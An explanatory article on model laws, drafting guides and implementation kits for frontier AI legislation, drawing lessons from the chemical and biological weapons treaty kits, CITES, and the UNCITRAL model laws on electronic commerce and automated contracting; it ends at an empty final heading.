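# Model laws and implementation guides for national frontier AI legislation

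## What model laws, drafting guides and checklists are

A model law is a statute that one body writes for other legislatures to enact. It takes effect only where a legislature passes it, and the legislature may change it first. Lawyers have used model laws for more than a century to make the laws of different places more alike, mostly in commerce, family matters and inheritance. Officials, scholars and campaign groups now write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. They also publish guides and checklists for legislators who prefer to draft their own rules or want to test existing ones.

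Model laws and guides are needed partly because too few people are trained to draft legislation. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes a chronic shortage of legislative drafters, and the drafters' Commonwealth association has put the use of AI in drafting on the agenda of at least two conferences. Drafters who also understand how a company trains an AI model must be even rarer.

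The companies, meanwhile, offer the same models everywhere. In the United States, IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites an estimate of 86 state bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and a count of 589 in 2025. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) warns that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Engine advocates for startups, which would bear the cost of complying. Most bills never pass, but Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, on subjects as varied as companion chatbots and health insurance. Only California and New York had broad safety statutes for frontier models at that point.

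The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) calls harmonizing law at this early stage "preventive", meaning that drafters settle common principles before national laws on a new subject have had time to diverge. Its usual example is electronic commerce.

### The tools and who issues them

UNCITRAL defines a model law as a legislative text that it recommends to states for enactment as part of their national law. A convention, or treaty, binds every state that joins it under international law, and a state can depart from the text only where the treaty allows. A model law is easier to negotiate because it has no signatories and is what UNCITRAL calls a "suggested pattern". UNCITRAL can also adopt a model law at an ordinary annual session, whereas a convention normally needs a diplomatic conference. It still asks states to change as little as they can, since each change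 reduces the uniformity that the text is meant to bring.

In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, a body of volunteer lawyers appointed by the states, does the same work. It calls a text a uniform act if it wants the same law everywhere, and a model act if the text can achieve most of its purpose even where some states adopt only parts of it. The Commission has members from every state but no power over the states, and its *About Us* page says it "can only propose". The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, which links the parliaments of former Soviet republics, is in the same position. *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (Tereschenko and Tokolov, 2025) describes drafting non-binding model laws as one of the Assembly's principal tasks. Scholars, whose only authority is their reputation, also write model laws.

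A campaign or policy group publishes a model bill in the hope that a legislator will introduce it. The text can look exactly like an official model law, but an official body must get representatives of many governments to agree on the wording before publication. A campaign group does not need that agreement, so it can move faster and ask for more. It also has no evidence yet that any government would accept the text.

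Guides and checklists can accompany a model law or take its place. UNCITRAL publishes its newer model laws with a guide to enactment, in which the drafters explain the background, point out provisions that a state may need to vary, and record the policy options they discussed. Where states are not ready for a common text, UNCITRAL may instead write a legislative guide, which sets out several possible solutions with their advantages and drawbacks. Governments can also use a legislative guide as a standard for reviewing their existing laws. A checklist is a shorter tool for review, listing points against which a legislator can compare a bill. Anyone can publish a checklist, and legislators are not required to follow it.

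An implementation kit is a set of sample clauses and checklists that helps a state pass implementing legislation, the national law that carries out its obligations under a treaty. Using the kit is optional, as with any other guide, but the treaty obligations are binding. Unlike a government that ignores a model law, one that rejects the kit must still find another way to comply with the treaty.

### From first draft to statute

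An official text can take a lot of work. At the Uniform Law Commission, anyone may propose a subject. A study committee decides whether to recommend an act, and a drafting committee then works with a hired expert, advisers from the American Bar Association and observers from interested groups. All the commissioners review the draft section by section at two or more annual meetings. The states then vote, with one vote each, and the act needs the support of a majority of the states present and at least twenty states. According to LegiSource's *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (2015), an act generally takes at least four years, and at that pace one approved in the summer of 2026 would have begun before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

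The Uniform Law Commission is slow, and it also generally avoids politically controversial subjects, as a 2018 report by the Wisconsin Policy Project noted. Frontier AI has become one. The Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists seven new committees on subjects such as deed fraud and pet custody after divorce, none of them on AI. An existing committee, listed in the Commission's *Study Committees*, deals with state governments' own use of AI. The American Law Institute, a private body that works with the Commission on commercial law, also has an AI project, but its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns liability for harm. This helps explain why campaign groups have written model bills on frontier AI and why legislators have borrowed from other states' statutes.

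A finished model text has fixed clauses and brackets. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Drafting Rules for Uniform Statutes & Regulations* (2023) reserves brackets for details that each state must fill in. In the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011), for example, one bracket reads "[insert name of state code]". Blanks like this do not make the law's substance differ from state to state, but others would. If a model text on frontier AI put the size of the models it covers in brackets, two states could enact it faithfully and regulate different companies.

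The next step is national adaptation, which can undo uniformity by accident. Capitol Weekly's *Using model or uniform acts for bill drafting* says a California drafter working from such a text should ask whether it conflicts with existing law, whether its terms already have another meaning elsewhere in the state's statutes, and how courts in other states have read it. The advice is to change little, but even changing punctuation to match local habit carries a risk. The Multistate Tax Commission gives the example of a rule that allows large sellers "who must file by the end of the month" to pay by check. Without commas around the quoted words, the rule applies only to large sellers with that deadline, but adding commas would imply that every large seller has it.

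How far states depart from a model law depends partly on its subject. UNCITRAL's arbitration model law is a set of interlocking procedures, and states have changed it relatively little. Its electronic commerce model law is more conceptual, and states have mostly kept the principles while varying the wording and the combination of provisions. A count of enactments does not show these differences. UNCITRAL (2026) cautions in its July status table that some states enacted an earlier version of a model law, and that national laws on cross-border insolvency follow the model law on that subject to varying degrees.

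Legislators then vote on the bill, and amend it to win votes. Brennen describes two examples from 2026. Connecticut adopted only one part of the California and New York pattern, protection for employees of frontier developers who report wrongdoing. Illinois legislators passed a bill that adds yearly third-party audits to the pattern. Legislators made these changes because they wanted different laws, not because of drafting mistakes, so no guide to enactment could have prevented them.

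Two statutes with the same words can have different effects once officials apply them. Laws often leave details to regulations that a ministry or agency writes later. California's SB 53, for instance, allows a state office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's. Another state could copy the clause, give the power to an agency that never uses it, and so impose a heavier reporting duty than California does.

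Courts may widen or close the gap. Elinson and Sitkoff's *When a Statute Comes With a User Manual* describes two features of uniform acts that help close it: each act instructs judges to interpret it so as to "promote uniformity", and each provision has an official comment. UNCITRAL also promotes uniformity across borders by collecting court decisions on its texts and translating summaries into the six official UN languages. A legislature that copies a neighbour's ordinary statute gets none of these aids unless it writes its own.

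### The terms of frontier AI law

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) uses a common definition of frontier AI, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced models. The comparison to today's models is a problem for drafters because developers have to know whether the law applies to a model, preferably before building it. Statutes therefore tend to replace the comparison with a numerical threshold.

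The number usually measures training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numerical values it contains, by computing over large amounts of data. Developers begin with a long pretraining run, mostly on text, and then refine the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards successful outputs. Deployment comes later, when the developer makes the model available to others. A developer may use a model extensively inside the company before then, and a law whose duties begin at deployment does not cover that period.

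Training computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a short piece of text: two while the model makes a prediction, and four while the training program works out the correction. Caputo puts the training data of leading models in early 2025 at around 15 trillion tokens. For an imaginary model with 400 billion weights, all of them active on every token, the total is

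6 × (4 × 10¹¹ weights) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the imaginary model would fall under the Act's heavier duties. It would stay below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 53 and in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.1 trillion weights to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

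What counts toward the training total matters as much as the figure a law sets. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. This partly answers an objection from Caputo, who argued in early 2025 that companies were turning from larger pretraining runs to "reasoning", which improves results by spending more computation when the model answers a question. If so, training totals become a poorer guide to what a model can do. California's count includes reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the computation the model then uses to answer questions.

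A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Catastrophic risk is the level of possible harm at which a developer's duties apply. SB 53 sets this at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. An incident report is a notice a developer must send to an authority within a set time after a serious failure or harm. In California the limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

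### The choices every drafter faces

Whoever drafts a frontier AI law, and whatever its aims, has to settle five questions.

1. Whom does the law cover? It may bind only the companies that train frontier models, or also those that sell, adapt or use them, and it may spare small firms. The answer has to be specific. Tereschenko and Tokolov criticise a draft AI model law for the post-Soviet states because it lists researchers, funders, developers and others together and gives none of them duties of their own. A person who merely funds research, they point out, cannot do what a developer can.

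2. What triggers a duty? Computation is easy to measure but says little directly about danger. Tests of a model's abilities come closer to the danger, but somebody has to run them and agree on what they show. An official can also name particular models, as the European Commission may. The drafter must choose a moment as well: the start of training, internal use, release or an accident. An early trigger gives the authorities more time and less to go on.

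3. What is the duty? The mildest laws require a developer to publish information. Stricter ones add outside audits or particular safeguards, and the strictest forbid some models outright or demand permission first.

4. Who enforces it? An existing office can start at once but may have nobody who understands the subject. A new regulator can hire such people but needs money and time. A model text can seldom settle this for every state, because their institutions differ.

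5. How do the thresholds change? A legislature can keep the figures in the statute and amend them itself, or let an agency revise them. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year but can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission has a duty to keep the EU's criteria up to date. Delegation is quicker. It also gives every state that copied the original text its own authority with its own timetable, so that the common threshold may last only until one of them revises it.

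## National legislation kits for the chemical and biological weapons treaties

When a national law carries out a treaty, the governments that negotiated the treaty have already settled most of these questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspection of chemical plants. It has 193 members, and each must write the ban into its own law. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty from The Hague, offers members an implementation kit for this purpose. It also counts every year how many members have legislated, so the kit has a longer record of results than most drafting aids.

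### From treaty to statute

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only states, so Article VII requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids to states, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. A member must not permit such activity in any other place under its control, and it must extend its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they are. It must also designate a National Authority, an office that deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and other members, and tell the OPCW what measures it has adopted.

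How the Chemical Weapons Convention enters national law depends on a state's constitution. In a monist legal system, international and national law form a single body of law. OPCW's *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001) explains that a monist state may need no separate act if its penal code and customs rules already meet the treaty's requirements. In other systems, the legislature has to pass an act. Even a monist state must set penalties in its own law, because the treaty contains no prison terms.

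The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives drafters much less instruction. Article IV, reproduced in *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), requires each member to do whatever is needed to outlaw biological weapons and to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from developing, making, acquiring or keeping them. The article does not expressly require criminal penalties, and it has no clause on nationals abroad or a national office. The treaty also has no organisation like the OPCW to check what members do. UNODA adds that the necessary measures depend on each state's circumstances and legal system.

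### The OPCW kit, clause by clause

The kit has two editions. OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) is fuller, with footnotes that link its clauses to articles of the treaty. OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit* (2014) keeps only the "initial measures", the minimum for a member with no chemical weapons or chemical plants to declare. The seven initial measures are definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a National Authority. Members had agreed in 2013 to use the same seven as the criteria for the OPCW's yearly count.

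Both editions open with a notice that disclaims liability and describes the clauses as illustrations "not meant as model provisions". The OPCW's web page nevertheless lists the kit under the heading *Model Implementing Legislation*.

The definitions come almost word for word from the treaty. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore lawfully hold chlorine to treat water, although the same chemical would be a weapon in an artillery shell. Because the definition depends on purpose, it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

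Three lists in the treaty, called Schedules, name the chemicals that need declarations and inspections. Bracketed options in the kit let drafters either refer to these lists or reprint them in the act. A reprinted list has to be updated when the treaty's list changes. The treaty's members changed Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect internationally in June 2020. Five years later, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), the new list applied in the national law of 82 members, in some of them automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. To limit this delay, the 2014 kit lets the government amend a reprinted list by regulation, without a new vote in the legislature.

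Some states cannot copy the definitions into their laws. A general penal code, for instance, may have no place for a page of chemical terminology, so the OPCW looks instead for a clause that gives treaty terms their treaty meaning. When a law's wording does match the kit's, the match is little evidence of the kit's influence. Kiribati's 2006 act, available from PacLII, a database of Pacific island law, defines chemical weapons in the same words as the 2010 kit because both took the definition from the treaty.

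The kit's list of prohibited acts follows Article I. Nobody may develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use a chemical weapon, make military preparations to use one, or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. A final item bans "any other activity prohibited to a State Party". The penal chapter sets penalties for the specific acts but not for this catch-all, perhaps because many courts would refuse to convict on so loose a description.

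The model text leaves blanks for the level of intent that a prosecutor must prove, the length of imprisonment and the range of fines. Each legislature must fill these in, so the same act could bring two years in prison in one country and life in another. Attempting the crime, conspiring to commit it or assisting it counts as committing it.

The kit treats an offence committed by a national in another country as though it had happened at home. It does the same for an offence committed by anyone in a foreign place under the state's control. Hong Kong had to rewrite the clause on nationals because it has no nationality of its own. According to a Hong Kong Legislative Council brief, the bill there applied to Chinese nationals who are permanent residents of Hong Kong.

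Ordinary companies notice the legislation mainly through its declaration requirements. Under the 2010 edition, a company that makes, processes or consumes Schedule 2 chemicals must report its past and planned activities, and the government uses these reports to prepare its own declarations to the OPCW. The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are stricter. A producer needs a licence and may make them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A footnote suggests exempting laboratories that synthesise less than 100 grams a year for any of these purposes except protective ones.

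The inspection clauses specify what happens if a company resists. The company must give the international inspectors, who arrive with a national escort team, access to its site and records, and must let them take samples. A company that does not object by a deadline is presumed to consent. If it objects, the National Authority applies for a search warrant, and an appeal against the warrant does not delay the inspection. The 2014 edition leaves nearly all of this to later regulations.

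Legislators who already have a bill can use a checklist instead. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation* lists the same duties in a few pages, with the treaty provision beside almost every item. The legal basis for regulations is one of the few items without a treaty reference, but the OPCW still includes it in its count.

States also add sections that the kit lacks. The contents list in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* has the usual sections on declarations, inspections and jurisdiction abroad, plus one that rules out official position and superior orders as defences.

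### The biological treaty and the 1540 matrix

For the biological treaty, VERTIC, a London research organisation, has done much of the work that the OPCW does for the chemical one. In March 2023 it published a *Model Law* for carrying out both the Convention and the related requirements of UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The Council adopted the resolution in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. It binds every UN member, including those that never joined the treaties. It is also more specific than Article IV, requiring states to adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors, secure dangerous materials and control their export. Drawing on both gives drafters some of the detail that the Convention leaves out.

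VERTIC treats the sample act as one tool among several. Its *NIM publishes BWC and CWC legislation survey templates* (2021) announced forms for comparing a state's existing laws with both weapons conventions and Resolution 1540. This comparison is a useful first step because many of the necessary offences may already exist. VERTIC's *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC* offers free drafting help and describes three ways to implement the chemical treaty: amending existing laws, passing an act on that treaty alone, or passing one act for several treaties on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

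The Security Council's 1540 Committee uses a matrix to record what each state has done. The matrix is a long table with a row for each activity that the law should forbid. A United Nations (2007) document from a meeting of experts on the biological treaty contains a table in this format. The entries do not name the state, but the laws they cite appear to be Austria's.

The rows on biological weapons show whether national law prohibits an activity and whether the state can penalise violators. For "possess", the entry on prohibition is section 177a of the Criminal Code, and the entry on penalties is the Criminal Code of 23 January 1974, as amended. The row for "manufacture/produce" also cites a Foreign Trade Act of 2005. A reader can find the provision on possession in minutes and check whether it covers biological agents. If a cell were empty, a drafter would know which offence to look for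 next.

VERTIC and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, maintain a similar database of each member state's measures for the biological treaty, though they cannot require governments to answer their questions. Walsh and Drobysz (2024) used the database to study export and border controls in Africa.

### How many states have legislated

In the OPCW's latest count, for 31 July 2025, 166 of 193 members had some implementing legislation. Of these, 130 (67% of the membership) had legislation covering all the initial measures, and 36 had legislation covering some of them. The other 27 members had no legislation or had not reported any. The table combines this count with those of OPCW (2024), OPCW (2022) and OPCW (2021), and with the 2013 baseline.

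| Year | Members with some legislation | Members covering all initial measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 142 | 107 |
| 2021 | 158 | 118 |
| 2022 | 158 | 122 |
| 2024 | 164 | 128 |
| 2025 | 166 | 130 |

The number of states with complete laws rose by 23 in twelve years, or about two a year. The pace increased after 2021, from 11 states in the previous eight years to 12 in the next four. The initial measures are only a minimum. States with declarable chemical plants also need rules on licensing, declarations and inspections, and only 118 members report full provisions on inspectors' access to facilities.

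Members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a wildlife treaty, can put more pressure on a state that fails to legislate than members of the weapons treaties can. In January 2026, CITES had 185 countries and the European Union as members and regulated trade in more than 40,900 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2026). Its National Legislation Project tests each member's law against four requirements. The law must designate authorities to manage the trade and advise on it, prohibit trade that violates the treaty, penalise that trade, and allow officials to confiscate the specimens.

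A country table from CITES (2025) grades national legislation. Category 1 is for legislation that generally meets all four requirements, Category 2 for one to three of them, and Category 3 for none. The treaty's secretariat makes the assessment, and a government can discuss it. The secretariat analysed Bahrain's law in July 2023, for example, and asked for clarifications. The table lists agreement on a revised analysis as the next step, which could move Bahrain to Category 1. The table also marks the members that need the urgent attention of the Standing Committee, which oversees the treaty between conferences. The committee can recommend that other members suspend trade in listed species with a state whose law falls short, which is costly for a country that exports timber or reptile skins.

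### What moved the numbers

The evidence that kits increased the number of members with implementing legislation is weak. National delegations received an implementation manual for the chemical treaty in the 1990s, when ratification was beginning and before either edition of the kit existed. By the end of 2001, only 59 members, 41% of the total, had told the OPCW what measures they had adopted. Every government has since had access to the same kit, but results still vary widely by region. All 23 Eastern European members have legislation covering the initial measures, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa. The kit may have helped in both regions, but it cannot explain the difference between them.

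Of the 27 states with no legislation, all but two have told the OPCW that they are preparing a draft. Some drafts have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again. The reasons the OPCW lists for delay include other priorities, elections, staff turnover and ministries that do not coordinate. Sample clauses can solve only one of the listed problems, a lack of drafting expertise, and only "a few" countries report having it.

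The record on National Authorities supports this reading. A government can usually designate one by regulation or administrative decision, and 192 of 193 members, all but Somalia, have done so. Far fewer have met the treaty requirements that need a vote in the legislature. A kit can save drafters months of work, but legislators still have to find time to pass the bill.

Assistance has probably done more, because it continues after the draft is finished. In the year to July 2025, the OPCW commented on legal texts from six states and held joint review sessions with Namibia and with São Tomé and Príncipe, which submitted the text of implementing legislation for the first time that year. It also brought a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to The Hague to discuss their bill.

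Some of the increase since 2013 in the number of states recorded as having complete laws may reflect late reporting of existing laws. The number rose by two between the 2024 and 2025 reports, and the OPCW newly recorded two states, the Philippines and Samoa, as complete after considering their latest submissions. It credits better contact with Pacific governments for Samoa's update.

Deadlines have a mixed record. In 2019 the members of CITES gave states in Categories 2 and 3 until a particular Standing Committee meeting to submit details of their measures. A later decision asks for the same details "as soon as possible" and sets no date. It also encourages Category 1 states to provide money or technical help. The need for a second decision suggests that the first deadline did not fully work.

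Sanctions are harder to judge. The chemical treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and the kit includes those restrictions, but a state that joins and never legislates escapes them. CITES can threaten its own members' trade, which should give a finance ministry a reason to care about a wildlife bill. But it combines the threat with deadlines, legal analysis and assistance, and slides from a briefing by CITES (2023) describe its approach to non-compliance as "supportive and non-adversarial". A state that moves up to Category 1 could be responding to any of these. Sustained help and a credible penalty seem more likely than sample clauses to get a stalled bill passed, though nobody has run the comparison that would prove it. Draft AI treaties that rely on national laws would face the same problem.

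### Law on paper

All these tools record whether a law exists, but a state can pass a law and never use it. For example, one column of the 1540 matrix has "enforcement" in its heading but records whether the state can penalise violators. A state with a penal code but no investigators would get the same entry as one whose prosecutors use the code every year.

Another weakness of the OPCW's figures is that they rely on governments' reports about themselves. In 2022 the OPCW said it had reviewed some states' legal texts and then corrected their submissions. When a state does not reply, its earlier status generally stands. Kiribati and Niue, both in the complete group, last sent updates in 2010.

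The OPCW lists Russia's legislation as covering all the initial measures, with an update in 2025. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused the Russian state of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison with a toxin, epibatidine. It also cited a British inquiry that held Russia responsible for the death of Dawn Sturgess, who was exposed to the nerve agent Novichok in 2018. Russia denies involvement in both cases. The OPCW's entry may still be correct, because implementing legislation mainly controls private people and companies, and the British accusation concerns the state itself. But "all initial measures" does not mean that a state complies with the treaty.

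The OPCW argues that states need legislation to prosecute offences. At a conference for 23 African states in April 2025, it used role-play exercises to show officials why. It also points out that more states have the essential criminal provisions than have the complete set. The treaty's ban on chemical weapons is fully implemented in the law of 153 states, and 150 have the corresponding penalties, so a court in those states could at least hear a case.

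This is a good argument for passing the law, but it does not answer the complaint about the count. To find out whether the laws work, the OPCW would need to know how many licences officials had refused, how many sites they had inspected and how many cases had reached court. International inspectors provide a partial check on the chemical industry, since they visit declared plants and can compare what they find with what the government reported. The biological treaty has no inspectors, so outsiders who want to know whether a member enforces its law have to look for court cases and official records themselves.

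## The UN model laws on electronic commerce and automated contracting

UNCITRAL completed the Model Law on Electronic Commerce in June 1996. Unlike the weapons-treaty kits, it had no treaty behind it, so UNCITRAL had to persuade governments that a law was worth passing. It could point out that many national laws, written with paper in mind, required contracts or records to be in writing, signed or kept in the original. As UNCITRAL explains, companies could not contract out of these requirements, so legislatures had to deal with them. In the resolution that accompanies the text of UNCITRAL (1996), the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider the Model Law when revising their laws, citing "the need for uniformity".

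### From paper rules to electronic ones

The Model Law applies to "data messages", meaning information generated, sent, received or stored by electronic or similar means. Its non-discrimination rule prohibits denying information legal effect solely because it is a data message. In a review of its electronic commerce texts, UNCITRAL (2025) says the rule is worded as a prohibition because a message can still be denied legal effect for other reasons, such as an unreliable method. For example, a court can refuse to enforce an emailed contract because of fraud, but not merely because it is an email.

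Non-discrimination alone does not help a trader whose national law requires a signed document. The drafters addressed this with functional equivalence. They identified the purpose of each paper requirement and wrote a test that an electronic message could pass by serving the same purpose. UNCITRAL (2026) sets out the current tests in a May note on merging its texts.

- **Writing.** A message counts as writing if its information is "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". A stored email passes. A message that disappears for good when the reader closes it does not.
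- **Original.** Some method must preserve the integrity of the information from the moment it was first in final form, and it must be possible to display the information to whoever is entitled to see it. Copies of a computer file can be identical, so the test depends on whether anyone has altered the content.
- **Signature.** Some reliable method must identify the person and indicate that person's intention about the information. A later UNCITRAL text adds that if the method did both in practice, nobody can escape the contract by calling it unreliable.

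Each state decides which contracts need a signature, and the Model Law sets out only how an electronic message can meet that requirement. This lets a short text fit very different legal systems.

The third principle, technology neutrality, means that the law neither requires nor favours a particular technology. None of the three tests mentions a specific technology, but the drafters had in mind electronic data interchange, in which companies' computers exchange orders and invoices in a fixed format. In 2005 UNCITRAL revised several rules to suit the internet, including those on when and where someone receives a message.

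The guide to enactment can also keep a cautious drafter from replacing "accessible" in the writing clause with "durable" or "unalterable". In it, UNCITRAL explains that it rejected such standards as too harsh, since even a document in pencil can count as writing. "Accessible" means that the data can be read and interpreted, which may require someone to keep the software that opens it, and "usable" includes use by another computer. The clause ends with a blank where a state can list exceptions. The guide suggests that a state might exclude warnings on products, for example, but advises against exceptions so broad that they defeat the law's purpose.

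### The same subject as a treaty

The United Nations (2005) convention on electronic communications in international contracts covers many of the same topics, with similar tests for writing, originals and signatures, but it applies only when the parties have their places of business in different states. It also adds rules, such as one that lets a person who makes a typing error on an automated order form withdraw the mistaken entry if the form gave no chance to correct it. The person must notify the other side as soon as possible and must not have benefited from the goods.

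The convention can also remove obstacles created by paper requirements in older treaties. A national statute cannot do this, because one state's law cannot settle what "writing" means in a treaty for all the other members. The UN Information Service lists removing these obstacles among the convention's goals and names the 1958 New York Convention on arbitral awards as an example of such a treaty.

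In October 2026 UNCITRAL listed 88 states, and 171 jurisdictions in all, with legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 Model Law. In its 1 September overview, UNCITRAL (2026) listed 21 parties to the convention, which took more than seven years to come into force, in March 2013. According to UNCITRAL's record of signatures, ten more states signed but never ratified it, including China and South Korea, which both have legislation on the Model Law list.

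The two numbers measure different things, so they do not show that model laws work better than treaties. The figure of 171 includes 66 American and Canadian states, provinces and territories, which cannot join a treaty separately. The figure of 88 includes states whose laws were only "influenced by" the Model Law, whereas a treaty party accepts the whole text apart from any permitted exclusions. The Model Law also had a nine-year head start, and a state that had already enacted it had less to gain from the convention.

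Of the 88 states on UNCITRAL's Model Law list, 34 have put substantive provisions of the convention into their own law, including 26 that have never joined it. Eight of the convention's 21 parties, including Russia and Cameroon, are not on that list.

Obligations under the treaty also vary by country. Russia applies the convention only where the parties to a contract have agreed to it, and Thailand excludes contracts with its state agencies.

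Trade agreements further complicate the comparison. The 2025 review cites a dataset of 465 international agreements with digital trade provisions, 42 of which call for national law to be consistent with the Model Law, and in 28 of those the commitment is binding. Some governments may therefore have enacted a voluntary text because a trading partner insisted. Neither count measures whether a court in one country will uphold an electronic contract made in another, which traders need to know.

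### How far national laws depart from the text

Notes to UNCITRAL's list qualify many of its entries. For 22 of the 88 states, the entry does not cover the provisions on certification and electronic signatures. Some notes may be wrong. UNCITRAL says Quebec enacted Canada's uniform act on the subject, but Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that every Canadian jurisdiction except Quebec did. UNCITRAL calls the list "only indicative" and advises readers to check each law.

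UNCITRAL also sent governments a questionnaire for its 2025 review, and 23 replied. Fifteen said their law was based on UNCITRAL texts, though three of these said only "mostly" or "partly". Twenty-one applied functional equivalence to writing, 20 to signatures and 17 to originals. Eleven said their law required a specific technology or method for electronic signatures, which seems to contradict technology neutrality, but most of these explained that any method could be valid and that more secure ones had a legal presumption in their favour. The answers are governments' descriptions of their own laws, and most governments did not reply.

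For *End-to-End Trade Digitalisation* (2025), the Russian research organisation ICLRC asked legal experts to compare UNCITRAL's rules with the law of 12 countries and the European Union. The table gives the number of jurisdictions in each group.

| Rule | UNCITRAL's rule | Another approach | No specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology neutrality in communications | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Writing | 6 | 7 | 0 |
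| Signature requirement | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Recognition of foreign signatures | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Legal recognition of automated contracting | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Attribution of automated actions | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Unexpected automated actions | 1 | 0 | 12 |

Most of the 13 jurisdictions accept the broad principle, but fewer than half follow UNCITRAL on what counts as writing. Only three follow it on foreign signatures, where cross-border traders would probably gain most from a common rule. ICLRC did not systematically verify the answers, and it concedes that the line between following UNCITRAL's rule and taking another approach is vague. The sample is also a poor guide to how faithfully states copy the Model Law, since seven of the jurisdictions, including Brazil, Indonesia and the EU, are not on the list of enacting states. The study is better evidence of how far UNCITRAL's approach has spread among large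 economies.

Article 13 of the Model Law covers attribution, which means determining whose message a data message legally is. Its first two paragraphs link a message to a sender. The next four allocate risk between sender and recipient, for example when a message turns out to be false. According to the May 2026 note, few states adopted these four paragraphs. UNCITRAL suggests the reason may be that allocating risk changes the substance of contract law.

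UNCITRAL has caused some of the variation. It has issued six electronic commerce texts since 1996, and they are not fully consistent. For example, the 1996, 2005 and 2017 texts use different tests for what counts as an original, so a state that enacts two of them twenty years apart can end up with two tests. In 2025 UNCITRAL's member states asked the secretariat to consolidate the texts. The Commonwealth Secretariat addressed the same problem that year with a single model bill on digital trade for Commonwealth countries.

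### Contracts made by automated systems

The newest of the six texts, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, dates from July 2024. A working group spent three sessions on it in 2022 and 2023, according to the UN General Assembly. The law applies to any computer system that can act without requiring a person to review or intervene. UNCITRAL's definition includes systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input may produce different results. The UN Information Service (2024) announced that the text would cover AI, "smart contracts" and transactions between machines.

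Suppose a supermarket chain's AI agent orders 40,000 crates of lemons instead of the usual 400, and the supplier's computer accepts. Under the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, nobody can deny the contract's validity solely because no person reviewed it. The same protection covers contracts written in computer code and contracts whose terms draw on changing information, such as a market price.

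If the chain and the supplier have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure determines whose order it was. Otherwise the order belongs to whoever uses the system to place it, here the chain, which cannot disown the order merely because the result was unexpected. The 1996 text, by contrast, attributed an automated message to the party that had programmed the system or had someone program it on its behalf. The change makes sense for AI, since a supermarket that buys an agent from a developer may have programmed none of it.

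An optional article could still protect the chain. It bars the supplier from relying on the order if the chain could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect it. A supplier that had delivered 400 crates a week for years would have trouble claiming ignorance. States that omit this article would decide the case under their existing law on mistakes.

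The 2024 Model Law does not address whether the developer should have tested the agent better, so a state could enact it in full and still have no AI safety law. It also does not affect rules on the design, commissioning, operation or use of automated systems, or consumer and data protection law.

There is no sign yet that any country has enacted the model law on automated contracting. UNCITRAL's September 2026 overview covers 11 model laws, the latest from 2022, but not this one. A country may still have enacted it, because UNCITRAL depends on governments to report their laws. Two years is also early for an enactment. The oldest laws on the current list for the 1996 model law on electronic commerce date from 1999. ICLRC's results suggest that the new text could fill a gap, since most of the jurisdictions it studied had no specific rule on attributing automated actions or on unexpected ones.

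### Why states wanted uniform rules

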